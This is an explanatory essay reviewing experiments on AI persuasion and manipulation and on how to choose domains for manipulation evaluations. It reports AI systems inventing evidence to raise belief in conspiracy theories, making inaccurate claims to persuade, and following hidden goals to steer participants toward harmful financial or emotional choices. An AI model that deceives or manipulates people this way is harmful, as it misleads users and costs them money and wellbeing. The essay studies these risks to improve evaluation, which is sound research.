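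Kuru and colleagues' experiment isn't unusual. The review gives a measured effect of the falsehood for only three health experiments: −0.09, −0.03 and −0.02. In 13 experiments on "other" subjects, the falsehood moved people by at least half a standard deviation in all but one condition, and by as much as three standard deviations. The evidence is limited, but it suggests that participants resisted both falsehoods and corrections about health.

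However, an average effect of zero can include people with opposite beliefs. Suppose a woman reads that COVID-19 vaccines contain microchips and finds the claim ridiculous, while her neighbour has believed it for years. The claim changes neither of their minds, because she rejects it and he already agrees with it. A correction may not change their minds either, but only he would be resisting the truth. To tell such people apart, researchers have to report results separately by what participants believed at the start.

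The data can't show whether this pattern holds across domains. The falsehood's effect was measured for only 54 of the 205 results, none of them on politics or the environment. Chan and Albarracín estimated the rest with a statistical model that used the correction and persistence effects as inputs. When they analysed only the 54 measured results, neither polarisation nor familiarity had a significant effect, and this analysis produced no estimate for health.

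An earlier review suggests that people who are easy to mislead can also be fairly easy to correct. *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) combined 52 results and found very large effects of misinformation, between 2.41 and 3.08 standard deviations. Corrections also had large effects, between 1.14 and 1.33, but much of the misinformation persisted. We would expect this if most participants knew nothing about the subject beforehand, so that the first message changed their beliefs a lot and the second only partly reversed the change.

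### AI systems arguing for and against the truth

A better test would have the same persuader argue both sides of a question with similar people. Conversational AI makes this practical, and researchers have tested it mainly on conspiracy theories.

In 2024 experiments by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, GPT-4 Turbo reduced participants' belief in conspiracy theories by about a fifth. The theories, which participants named themselves, spanned politics, health and history, and included the assassination of John F. Kennedy, COVID-19 and the 2020 presidential election. Belief also fell among people who said the theory was important to their identity, though this doesn't show that importance made no difference. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

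Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, then tested whether AI could also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they felt uncertain about, and an AI system argued either for or against it. The study used theories people were uncertain about because committed believers and committed sceptics differ in many ways besides this belief, so comparing how far the AI could move each group would have been unfair. A separate check classified 91% of the theories as false.

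In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o with virtually all its safeguards removed. Participants' belief in a conspiracy theory started at about 55 out of 100. It fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued for it, a difference in size that could be due to chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories just as readily and had similar effects, lowering belief by 12.9 points and raising it by 11.9. One participant's confidence that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the AI supplied invented evidence.

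These people were not generally better at resisting falsehood. They even rated the AI that argued for the conspiracy theory as more informative and its arguments as stronger, perhaps because it told them things they hadn't heard before and agreed with a theory they already found partly credible.

The truth did have one advantage in the first experiment. Arguing against the theory shifted 16% of people by at least 40 points, while arguing for it shifted only 7% that far. Part of this difference may be a ceiling effect, because a person who starts at 65 can drop 40 points but can rise only 35.

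#### Correcting what the AI had taught

After the conversations, the researchers told people in the conspiracy-promoting group that the AI had misled them, then had an AI rebut the false claims one by one in a second conversation. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The participant who had become 99% confident about the chemicals ended at 10%.

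A new false belief is apparently easy to remove, as with the invented falsehoods in Walter and Murphy's review. The participants whom the AI had deceived had held their stronger belief for only a few minutes. They also received an unusually good correction, because it answered the exact claims that had persuaded them and included an admission of the deception. Someone who picked up a conspiracy theory online three years ago has probably forgotten the original claims and is unlikely to hear from the person who made them up.

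#### When the AI has to be accurate

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it promoted conspiracy theories, the share of its claims that were clearly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. It also became less persuasive, raising belief in them by 4.6 points. Its effect when arguing against them barely changed, with belief falling by 11.0 points.

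When the AI could invent evidence, people moved about as far towards a falsehood as towards the truth. When it was told to stick to the facts, they moved less than half as far towards the falsehood, probably because few good facts support a false theory. The same people's beliefs about the same topics might therefore look well protected from falsehood in a test with an honest AI system but not in a test with a dishonest one.

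Refusals could mislead a tester in a similar way. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories. A tester who included those conversations in an average would find little change in belief, but the participants would never have faced a real attempt to persuade them.

Costello and colleagues also asked people to write mock social media posts. Arguing against the conspiracy theory made the posts considerably more accurate, while arguing for it had little effect on their accuracy. People may entertain a doubtful theory privately without wanting to repeat it in public. If so, a domain could be open to falsehood when researchers measure belief but fairly resistant when they measure what people share.

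Arguments for and against conspiracy theories both worked across topics, but the sizes of the two effects, and their relative strength, varied. So even among conspiracy theories, how far people can be misled about a topic may be an imperfect guide to how far they can be corrected. The experiments also leave out people who are certain that a theory is true or that it is nonsense. These people matter most to this question because they may well respond differently to each side.

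#### Questions with a right answer

Conspiracy theories are an unusual domain because most people can't check them and many find them entertaining. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports an experiment in a more ordinary domain, an online quiz that people took for a reward. During the quiz, a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human with an incentive to succeed, tried in real time to steer them towards the correct answer or a wrong one.

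Claude was more persuasive than the humans both when it argued for correct answers, which raised the quiz takers' accuracy, and when it argued for wrong ones, which lowered it. The AI advantage depended on whether the answer was correct and on which model did the persuading. It also shrank over repeated interactions, while the humans' persuasiveness did not. The researchers suggest that AI systems may be more persuasive because they express more conviction, which they can do as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one.

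The quiz takers' answers weren't tied to their identity, and they had a reason to get them right, so they were motivated to resist wrong answers. But that motivation only helps people who can tell which answer is right.

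## Do the differences come from people or from the AI system?

In the quiz experiment, AI's advantage over human persuaders depended partly on which model was used. Differences between domains could also depend partly on the model. If an AI system barely changes beliefs about health, people may be resistant to persuasion on that topic, or the AI may have argued badly, made few arguments or declined to argue.

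A measured change in belief can't show whether differences between domains come from people or from the AI system. In the Bayesian formula, the change depends on both the evidence in the message (n) and the evidence behind the existing belief (n₀). Suppose messages in two domains each point 50 points away from what people think. In the first domain, the message is worth two observations and the existing belief is worth eight, so beliefs move by 2 ÷ (8 + 2) × 50, or 10 points. In the second, the message is worth half an observation and the existing belief is worth two, so beliefs move by 0.5 ÷ (2 + 0.5) × 50, which is also 10 points. The two domains look equally resistant, although people have four times as much evidence for their beliefs in the first.

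Asking participants what they thought of the AI helps only a little. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, participants rated the AI's knowledge lowest in health, but those who weren't convinced may have rated it lower for that reason. A better method is to change the persuader while keeping the people and topics the same.

### Different persuaders on the same issues

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did this in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025. In three experiments, 42,357 people in the United Kingdom took part a total of 76,977 times. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes to an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

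The first experiment compared models on ten issues. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, raised agreement by 1.2 points, which could be due to chance. Llama 3.1 405B, about 800 times larger, raised it by 8.7 points. The researchers assigned people to models at random, so differences between the people can't explain the gap. Someone who tested only the smallest model might have concluded that the British public would barely change its mind on any of the ten issues.

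A model's persuasiveness depends on more than its size. The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size but differ in their post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a huge body of text. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that training a model with 100 times as much computing power as the leading models of the time would add 3.2 points. Giving the AI personal information about the participant added 0.4 points.

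### More claims and less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also randomly gave the AI one of eight sets of instructions. It moved opinions by 8.3 points when they told it only to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 points when they told it to concentrate on facts and evidence. Telling it to appeal to participants' moral values, or to draw out their views before arguing, worked less well than telling it only to be persuasive.

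The researchers explain this by information density, the number of fact-checkable claims the AI makes in a conversation. Across the eight sets of instructions, density and persuasion correlated at 0.77, although the interval is very wide (0.09 to 0.99). Each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Across all the experimental conditions, density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that an AI influenced voters much less when told to avoid facts.

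However, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the AI's instructions, not the number of claims it made. An AI that focuses on evidence may also sound more confident or organise its case better, and people may be responding partly to those qualities.

The additional claims were often wrong. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as more accurate than not. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to focus on facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation and only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The table compares the average conversation with the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions.

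| | Average conversation | Most persuasive combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion (points) | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Change among people who initially disagreed (points) | 15.2 | 26.1 |
| Fact-checkable claims | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Inaccurate claims | 16% | 30% |

The false claims don't seem to have made these conversations more persuasive. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also told one model to make up evidence whenever that would help, but this didn't make it more persuasive. This was a weak test, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The simplest explanation is that the AI gets less accurate as it searches for more to say, and that most people can't tell which claims are wrong.

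### Topics with many usable facts

If the number of claims matters, a topic could look more susceptible to persuasion just because the AI can make more claims about it. Two of the issues in the first experiment were whether Britain should invest in high-speed rail and whether it should strip citizenship from minors who leave to join terrorist groups. An AI system arguing about rail can cite costs, journey times, passenger numbers and the experience of other countries. The citizenship question depends more on values. If the AI made 20 claims about rail and five about citizenship, and each claim added 0.3 points, rail would look 4.5 points more susceptible even if people were equally resistant on both issues.

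This is an inference, because the 0.3 points comes from comparing instructions, not issues. If a topic has many facts, people may also have already heard more of them, which would make each one less persuasive. On another topic, one decisive fact could be more persuasive than twenty minor ones.

In the conspiracy experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, restricting GPT-4o to accurate arguments made it less persuasive mainly when it argued for the side with few true facts. This is some evidence that the differences come partly from the AI system, and that which topics resist persuasion most might depend on whether the AI is honest.

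#### Variation between the 707 issues

Hackenburg and colleagues' data could help test this idea, but they don't report how much persuasion varied by issue. Their 170 supplementary tables break down the results by other factors, such as model, instruction and training method.

Simply ranking the issues by their measured effects would be misleading. The researchers spread about 70,600 persuasive conversations and 5,400 control conversations over 697 of the issues, which is roughly 101 and 8 per issue. The published standard errors imply that people's final answers vary by about 15 points around what their first answers would predict. The standard error of the effect on one issue would then be:

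√(15² ÷ 101 + 15² ÷ 8) = 5.5 points

Many issues at the top of such a ranking would be there by luck. If the control group's opinions changed by the same amount on every issue, the researchers could combine all the control conversations, which would reduce the error to about 1.5 points. They could then estimate how much persuasion varied between issues and check whether opinions moved further on issues where the AI made more claims.

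### When the AI declines to argue

An AI system can also fail to persuade because it doesn't try. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) told ten models to argue for 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and acts that almost everyone considers harmful, such as violence and human trafficking. GPT-4o played the person the models were trying to persuade. It also judged whether each reply was an attempt at persuasion, and agreed with the majority of three human judges 84% of the time.

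All ten models argued for the harmless facts and opinions. Only Anthropic's Claude models refused on some controversial issues and on undermining human control. They and Llama 3.1 8B also refused to promote some conspiracy theories. The models differed most on the harmful acts. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro argued for them in most cases, while Claude 4 Opus did so in about 30%.

Some replies were neither refusals nor attempts at persuasion. When asked to argue for a harmful act, Qwen3-32B often discussed the subject without recommending the act, for instance by explaining how the police study such crimes. A researcher who counted only outright refusals would have mistaken these replies for failed attempts at persuasion.

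These results come from models available in mid-2025, and safeguards have changed since then. Kowal and colleagues (2025) told Google about their findings, and that August their paper *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* reported that the latest version of Gemini 2.5 was at least 50 percentage points less willing to argue for extreme positions. GPT-5.2's refusals to promote conspiracy theories also suggest that safeguards have tightened. A software update could therefore make a domain look more resistant even if people were no harder to persuade.

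Kowal and colleagues sorted their statements mainly by how harmful they were, so the results don't show whether models refuse more often in health than in finance. Akbulut and colleagues suspected that safety guardrails had made their AI less flexible in health, but an AI can be less flexible without refusing.

#### Adjusting for refusals

Suppose an AI system moves beliefs by 10 points whenever it argues, in both finance and health, but declines to argue in 40% of health conversations. The average effect in health would be only 6 points.

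Researchers can't safely correct this by leaving out the refusals. The AI may have refused because of something the person said, such as that she was pregnant, so the remaining participants would no longer be comparable with the control group. A better correction is to keep everyone and divide the average effect by the share of conversations in which the AI argued:

6 ÷ 0.6 = 10 points

DellaVigna and Gentzkow's persuasion rate makes a similar adjustment for people whom a message never reached. The calculation assumes that a refusal has no effect of its own, which may be wrong. A person who sees an AI refuse to defend a claim could take that as a sign that the claim is false or dangerous.

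### Persuasion that nobody asked for

In most of these experiments, researchers told the AI to persuade, but people usually come to a chatbot for information or advice. In *Spontaneous Persuasion* (April 2026), Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra audited what models do in that situation. They took questions from four Reddit forums, covering marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of complicated subjects, and simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. One of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labeled the persuasive techniques in the replies. In half the conversations, the model had no instruction to persuade.

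Even without that instruction, all but three of 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasion technique. The labels are broad enough that ordinary explanation can count as persuasion. The most common technique, the "logical appeal", appeared in 69% of replies, and it's hard to give useful advice without offering reasons. By comparison, 63% of popular human comments on the same questions contained a technique, and 23% contained a logical appeal.

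The techniques depended heavily on the topic. Logical appeals appeared in 82% of replies on the forum for simple explanations, 78% on marketing and 76% on politics, but were much less common on mental health. In mental health replies, 53% contained encouragement, compared with 20% across all topics. The simulated user's manner, such as arguing or venting, made much less difference than the topic.

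An experimenter who gave the same model the same brief instructions in two domains might therefore be comparing reasoned argument in one with reassurance in the other. Either could be more effective, depending on what people's attitudes are based on, as in the experiment with the made-up lemphur. The audit can't show which works better, because the users were simulated and Poungpeth and colleagues didn't measure changes in belief.

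Telling the models to persuade also changed their behaviour. Logical appeals rose to 77% of replies, while prompts to reflect, which had been fairly common, fell to 4%. A domain's ranking in an experiment where models are told to persuade may therefore be a poor guide to its ranking in everyday use.

### Financial and emotional decisions

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared two domains directly in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They randomly assigned 233 people to financial or emotional decisions and to one of three versions of GPT-4o. One version gave neutral help, one had a hidden goal of steering the person towards a particular harmful option, and one had the same hidden goal plus a list of manipulative tactics.

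Each participant considered three imaginary situations. The financial ones involved choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop. The emotional ones involved low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product that didn't exist or a habit of blaming oneself. Participants rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

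The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option. Sabour and colleagues measured the difference with Cohen's h, which is calculated from the two shares like this:

h = 2 × arcsin(√share with the manipulative AI) − 2 × arcsin(√share with the neutral AI)

The point differences, persuasion rates and odds ratios are calculated from the percentages. The study's abstract gives slightly different financial figures, but those in its results section match the reported value of h.

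| Decisions | Neutral AI | AI with a hidden goal | Difference (points) | Persuasion rate | Odds ratio | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 33.1 | 46% | 4.0 | 0.68 |
| Emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 29.5 | 34% | 5.0 | 0.68 |

Sabour and colleagues conclude that people were more susceptible in finance, possibly because they trust an AI system to be objective about numbers. They base this on the finding that 49.4% of financial decisions shifted towards a harmful option, compared with 32.2% of emotional ones. But these figures include people who talked to the neutral AI, who also made more harmful choices in financial decisions than in emotional ones. Manipulation had about the same additional effect in both domains. Financial decisions look more susceptible by point difference or persuasion rate, emotional decisions look more susceptible by odds ratio, and there is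 no difference by Cohen's h.

The result doesn't show that the domains are equally resistant either, because each group had only about 40 people. Even if we treat each person's three decisions as independent, the true values of h could differ by about 0.36 in either direction, more than half the size of the effect.

#### The same AI behaved differently in each domain

The AI with the list of tactics used them at different rates for each kind of decision. It used false urgency in 3.0% of its replies about finance and 0.3% of those about emotional problems. Its most common tactic, appealing to pleasant feelings, appeared in 46% of its replies about emotional problems and 30% of those about finance. Guilt was rare in both but about twice as common in the conversations about emotional problems.

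The list of tactics may even have reversed the ranking of the domains. Without the list, the AI raised people's ratings of the option it was secretly promoting by 0.48 standard deviations in finance and 0.56 in emotional decisions, compared with the neutral AI. With the list, the figures were 0.68 and 0.34. The groups were small, so the reversal could be due to chance, but it shows the risk of ranking domains using one version of one persuader.

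The domain labels also call for some caution, because Sabour and colleagues counted choosing a weight-loss medicine as a financial decision, when it would be a health topic in most studies. They also invented all the products and situations in both domains, so the study did not test beliefs people already held about their own lives.

### An experiment to separate the causes

To find out whether people resist persuasion more in one domain than another, researchers would have to give them equally good arguments in each. Messages about pensions and sleeping tablets can't use the same words, but they could, for example, all be 200 words long, contain five accurate facts and avoid emotional appeals. Independent readers could rate the arguments beforehand so that researchers could match their strength across domains.

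A written message is a reasonable substitute for a conversation in this kind of test. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 3.6 points more. The message therefore had about two thirds of the conversation's effect, and it gave the AI no chance to change tactics or refuse halfway through.

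The AI's arguments could be compared with human-written ones. Suppose both move beliefs by 8 points in finance, compared with a control group that reads about something unrelated. If the AI's arguments move beliefs by only 4 points in health while the human-written ones still move them by 8, the smaller effect comes from the AI. If both move beliefs by only 4 points, either people resist persuasion more in health or good arguments are harder to find there.

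Researchers could help separate these last two explanations by randomly giving people two, five or eight facts on each topic. If each fact changes people's minds less in health, even though readers rated the facts as equally strong, the difference probably comes from the people. If each fact has the same effect in both domains but an unrestricted AI finds fewer of them in health, the difference comes from the number of facts the AI can offer.

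The researchers would then add ordinary AI conversations to see how people respond to the AI's normal behavior. They would label each AI reply as an attempt to persuade, a refusal or neither, and count its claims and tactics. They would also need many topics in each domain, so that a few unusual ones didn't determine the result.

Hackenburg and colleagues come closest to this design. They randomly assigned models and instructions, counted the claims, used both written messages and conversations, and had a control group that received no persuasion. But they tested only political issues and had no human-written arguments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compares AI with human persuaders, but also covers only policy issues. In that study, AI lost its advantage over the strongest persuaders when limited to human throughput, which fits the idea that the amount of information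 matters.

The studies that compare domains have weaker controls. Akbulut and colleagues tested one AI in three domains and counted its manipulative tactics, but their comparison cards differed in style and persuasiveness. Sabour and colleagues used a neutral AI in both domains, but had no group that went without advice. Kowal and colleagues recorded refusals on hundreds of topics, but had no human participants.

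## Which domains should tests of AI manipulation cover?

Developers release new models too often to run an experiment with matched arguments in every domain each time. They have to pick a few domains, and the best choice depends on what they want to learn. To find out whether a new model is more persuasive than the last one, they need topics on which the two will differ measurably. If they want to know how much harm the model could do, they need to know where people use it and what they could lose there.

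Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that the order of models by persuasiveness was almost the same on two political issues. A few topics may therefore be enough to rank models within politics, but it's unclear whether the order would hold in health or finance. Even a perfect ranking of models wouldn't show which domain is the most dangerous.

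### Topics on which people have weak opinions

Some tests use topics on which people are easy to persuade. For its 2024 study *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, Anthropic picked 28 fairly new issues, such as ethical rules for space exploration and the moderation of online content. The company expected people to have less settled views on these than on long-running controversies.

Participants rated a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument for it of about 250 words, then rated the claim again. The arguments came from human writers or from one of five Claude models. Among both the small and the large models, each new generation was more persuasive than the one before, and the arguments of the best model, Claude 3 Opus, were about as persuasive as the human ones. Most ratings stayed the same or rose by one point. With shifts this small, the models would have been even harder to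 tell apart on topics where people barely change their views.

Suppose that a new model moves weak opinions by 10 points out of 100 and an old one moves them by 8. On a topic where people are only a quarter as easy to persuade, the effects would be 2.5 and 2 points, so the gap between the models falls from 2 points to 0.5. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap, researchers need roughly this many people:

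people per model = 16 × (standard deviation of answers ÷ gap)²

If the standard deviation is 15 points, testers need 900 people per model on the easy topic and 14,400 on the resistant one. The easy topic needs fewer people only if the gap between models shrinks as people become more resistant. If the new model had a two-point lead on every topic, resistant topics would work just as well.

Tests of weak opinions reveal little about beliefs people have held for years. For comparison, Anthropic also had Claude 2 argue against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and people's ratings hardly changed. But people hold most beliefs that matter to them more firmly than a first impression of space ethics and less firmly than an indisputable fact.

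Tests on unfamiliar topics may also overstate how well lying works. Anthropic gave its models four kinds of instructions, and the most persuasive kind let them make up facts and sources. By contrast, when Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make up evidence about British political issues, it became no more persuasive. The two studies used different models and formats, but people may find it harder to spot an invented fact about a subject they have never thought about.

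### Domains where mistakes are costly

Google DeepMind chose domains where manipulation could have serious consequences. Akbulut and colleagues recommend testing a model in the high-risk domains where people are likely to use it, which for a general-purpose chatbot may include health, money and politics. The case for this is strong, because a test about space exploration could not show that a model frightens people out of taking their medicine.

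King describes the aim slightly differently, as testing high-stakes settings where somebody could misuse AI. These aims can lead to different domains, because ordinary users decide what to ask a chatbot, while a criminal picks the subject that pays best. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers influence operations and scams, including a network of fake dating apps built to defraud their users. The company selected its most notable cases, so they don't show how common each kind of misuse is, but they do suggest that tests should cover romance. Akbulut and colleagues name romance, companionship and mental health as contexts they didn't study.

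A test in a high-stakes domain can also have low stakes for its participants. In the American policy study, participants could give up at most a $3 bonus, and in the finance study they could stake an extra $1. Someone who would bet a dollar on a chatbot's advice might still call the bank before moving a pension, so participants in a finance test may be less careful than they would be with their own savings.

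### The beliefs people are least willing to change

Testers could instead use the most resistant beliefs as a stress test. An AI system that can change voters' minds about the president could probably also change their minds about many less resistant topics, such as drainage policy.

An AI's failure to persuade people on a hard topic is much less informative. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, AI systems moved voters far less on the American presidential election than on the Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. Someone who tested only the presidential election would have badly underestimated how far AI could move opinion on the ballot measure.

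Topics on which people are hard to persuade become more useful as models improve, because once a model gets almost the highest possible score on an easy test, that test can't show whether the next model is more capable. Anthropic's indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, could serve as an extreme example of a hard topic. In 2024, Anthropic used them to check that people weren't changing their answers at random, but it would be alarming if a future model made many people doubt them.

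It is hard to predict which beliefs will resist persuasion, because resistance depends on the kind of message. People with a strong moral view may dismiss a practical argument but be persuaded by a moral one. A test that allowed only facts and figures could therefore pass a model that is dangerously good at exploiting guilt. And if King is right that users may be more susceptible when discussing deeply held beliefs, those beliefs would be an easy test of a model's ability to manipulate rather than a hard one.

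### A random sample of topics

Testers who pick topics because they are easy, important or resistant to persuasion can't estimate the average effect across the domain. A random sample of topics can provide that estimate, with a margin of error that shrinks as the number of topics grows. Random sampling also prevents a developer from choosing, even by accident, the topics on which its model looks safest. If testers draw new topics for each model, developers can't train a model to behave well on just those topics.

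However, a model can have a small average effect across topics and still be dangerous on a few of them. If it could do serious harm on one topic in every hundred, a random sample of 50 topics would have about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of including none of the dangerous ones.

A simple random sample also gives every topic the same weight, so a question about a rare parasite counts as much as one about back pain. Developers could fix this by drawing topics from real conversations in proportion to how often they come up, as long as they protect users' privacy. They could then add topics they know to be dangerous and report those results separately to avoid distorting the average.

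### Can one domain stand in for another?

If results from one domain carried over to the rest, developers could choose whichever domain was cheapest to test. Whether they carry over depends on what the developer wants to know. A simple model of the results splits each effect into four parts:

effect = overall mean + model + domain + interaction

The overall mean is the average effect across all AI models and domains. The model term is how much more or less persuasive an AI model is than average, and the domain term is how much more or less people change their minds in a domain than average. The interaction is whatever remains, such as an AI model being unusually unpersuasive on health because of its safeguards.

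Suppose people move 10 points on average. Model A is 2 points more persuasive than average and model B is 2 points less. People move 4 points more than average in finance and 4 points less in health. If model and domain don't interact, model A would move people by 10 + 2 + 4 = 16 points in finance. The table shows the other results, and what might happen with an interaction.

| | Finance | Policy | Health | Average |
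|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, no interaction | 16 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| Model B, no interaction | 12 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Model A, with interaction | 17 | 14 | 5 | 12 |
| Model B, with interaction | 11 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Without the interaction between model and domain, people are much harder to persuade about health, but model A is still 4 points more persuasive than model B in every domain. A developer who only wants to know which model is more persuasive could test finance and skip health. With the interaction, every average stays the same, but model A loses 3 points in health and model B gains 3. Model A then trails by 2 points in health (4 − 6 = −2), so a developer who tested only finance would wrongly conclude that model A is more persuasive about health too.

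An interaction doesn't have to change which model leads. In finance and policy it makes model A's lead bigger, so testing either domain would still correctly predict which model leads in the other.

Keeping the same order isn't enough if the developer treats any effect above a set threshold, say, 10 points, as dangerous. Even without an interaction, model B would be over the threshold in finance and under it in policy and health. A developer who tested model B only in health would release it without knowing it was dangerous in finance.

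#### What Google DeepMind's results can show

Akbulut and colleagues report that none of their three domains was highly predictive of the others, and King concludes that success in one domain doesn't predict success in another. Akbulut and colleagues did find that the AI's advantage over the cards differed between domains. But they tested only one model, so they couldn't tell whether the differences came from the domains themselves or were particular to that model, and three domains are too few to reveal much of a pattern. To find out whether finance results predict health results, researchers would have to test several models in both domains and check whether the same models do well in each.

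The study contains a hint about whether one domain could stand in for another when ranking models. The AI had two sets of instructions, which work a little like two versions of a model. With instructions to manipulate, it strengthened more people's beliefs in all three domains, as we would expect if the domains ranked models in the same order, although the lead in policy was only one point and could easily be chance.

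#### Seven models on two political issues

Chen and colleagues provide better evidence, because they compared seven models in two experiments with 19,145 participants. Each participant was assigned a proposal either to raise the American federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour or to let immigrants who are in the country illegally pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge local residents.

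In the first experiment (August 2025), the AI always argued for the tuition proposal or against the higher minimum wage. In the second (November 2025), it argued against whatever view the participant had just given. The control groups mostly watched an unrelated video. The table shows how many percentage points each model added to the share of people on the side it argued for.

| Experiment | Model | Tuition | Minimum wage |
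|---|---|---|---|
| August | Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| | Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| November | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3 | 16.7 |
| | GPT-5 | 15.8 | 14.5 |
| | Gemini 3 | 15.2 | 13.6 |
| | Grok 4 | 12.0 | 10.7 |

In November, the four models ranked in the same order on both issues. Two random orderings of four models would match only about 4% of the time (1 in 24). In August, the bottom two models swapped places, but they were never more than a point apart. Refusals can't explain the ranking, since the models argued their side in nearly every conversation.

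Chen and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to persuade carries over from one issue to another. That seems right for these two issues, but both are well-known questions of public policy. The models' safeguards had little effect on either issue, whereas on health topics they might limit one company's model more than another's.

How far the AI moved people depended heavily on which side it argued for. In November, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved people by 26.2 points when it argued for a proposal and 11.8 when it argued against one. For Grok 4, the figures were 16.9 and 7.9. The order of the models barely changed, although GPT-5 matched Claude when arguing against the proposals. Chen and colleagues didn't randomly assign the side, so opponents of the proposals may have been easier to persuade, or the case for the proposals may have been stronger. A test in which the AI argued for only one side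 could rank the models correctly but give a badly wrong estimate of how far they move people.

#### Instructions can change the ranking

The ranking seems to depend more on the instructions than on the issue. Chen and colleagues simply told half of the AI systems to persuade, and gave the others the prompt that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues, which told them to rely on information. The table shows the November results in percentage points, averaged across both issues and both sides.

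| Model | Plain instruction | Told to use information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 was the most persuasive model with the plain instruction and the least persuasive when told to use information. Some of the gaps between models are small enough to be due to chance, but the August experiment had a similar result. GPT-4.1 fell from 17.1 points to 12.7 and from second place to last.

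A developer could therefore test two models in ten domains and rank them wrongly in all ten because its prompt suited only one of the models. To find out how persuasive a model can be, testing several prompts in one domain may be a better use of money than testing the same prompt in several domains.

Developers could check whether a political test can replace a health test by running perhaps eight models through both, each with several prompts. If the results agreed closely, developers could give most new models only the cheaper test. They would still need to repeat the comparison from time to time, since changing a model's medical safeguards could alter its health results without affecting its political ones.

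### Why the most susceptible domain may not be the riskiest

The domain where an AI system changes the most minds won't necessarily be the one where it does the most harm. A rough estimate of the harm multiplies three numbers:

harm = people reached × share who are misled × average loss

Suppose 10 million people ask a chatbot about pensions, and it manipulates 1% of them into a bad decision that loses them £5,000 each. Those 100,000 people lose £500 million in total. Suppose 200,000 people ask it about collectible watches, and it misleads 20% of them, who lose £1,000 each. Those 40,000 people lose £40 million in total. The pension losses are more than 12 times as large, even though someone who asks about watches is 20 times as likely to be misled.

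An experiment of ordinary size could easily miss the problem with pensions. If 10% of people would make the bad decision anyway and the chatbot raises this to 11%, researchers would need nearly 15,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Akbulut and colleagues had about 10,000 people across their nine studies combined. In health, the AI with manipulative instructions beat the cards by only about one point at getting people to give up money for a supplement trial. That difference may be due to chance, but a real effect of that size would matter a great deal across millions of users.

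A scammer who has to pay to reach each person would instead compare the gain per person reached, which is £50 for pensions (1% of £5,000) and £200 for watches (20% of £1,000). Watches would be more profitable, even though misleading advice about pensions does more harm overall. Developers worried about criminals using their model therefore have good reason to test the domains in which people are easily persuaded. For a chatbot's everyday behaviour, the domains with the most users matter more.

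The everyday estimate also needs to include propensity, or how often the chatbot tries to manipulate anyone. If it tries in only one in a thousand pension conversations, the expected loss falls from £500 million to £500,000. By contrast, someone misusing a model can tell it to manipulate every time.

Data on what people ask chatbots can help estimate how many people a model reaches in each domain. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji and colleagues found that 5.7% of messages were about health, fitness, beauty or self-care, and 1.9% were about relationships or personal reflection. People were then sending ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week, so roughly 1 billion a week fell in the first category and 340 million in the second. The study had no separate category for money or politics. It also counted messages, not people, and a single category can cover requests as different as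 asking for a stretching routine and asking whether to stop taking a medicine.

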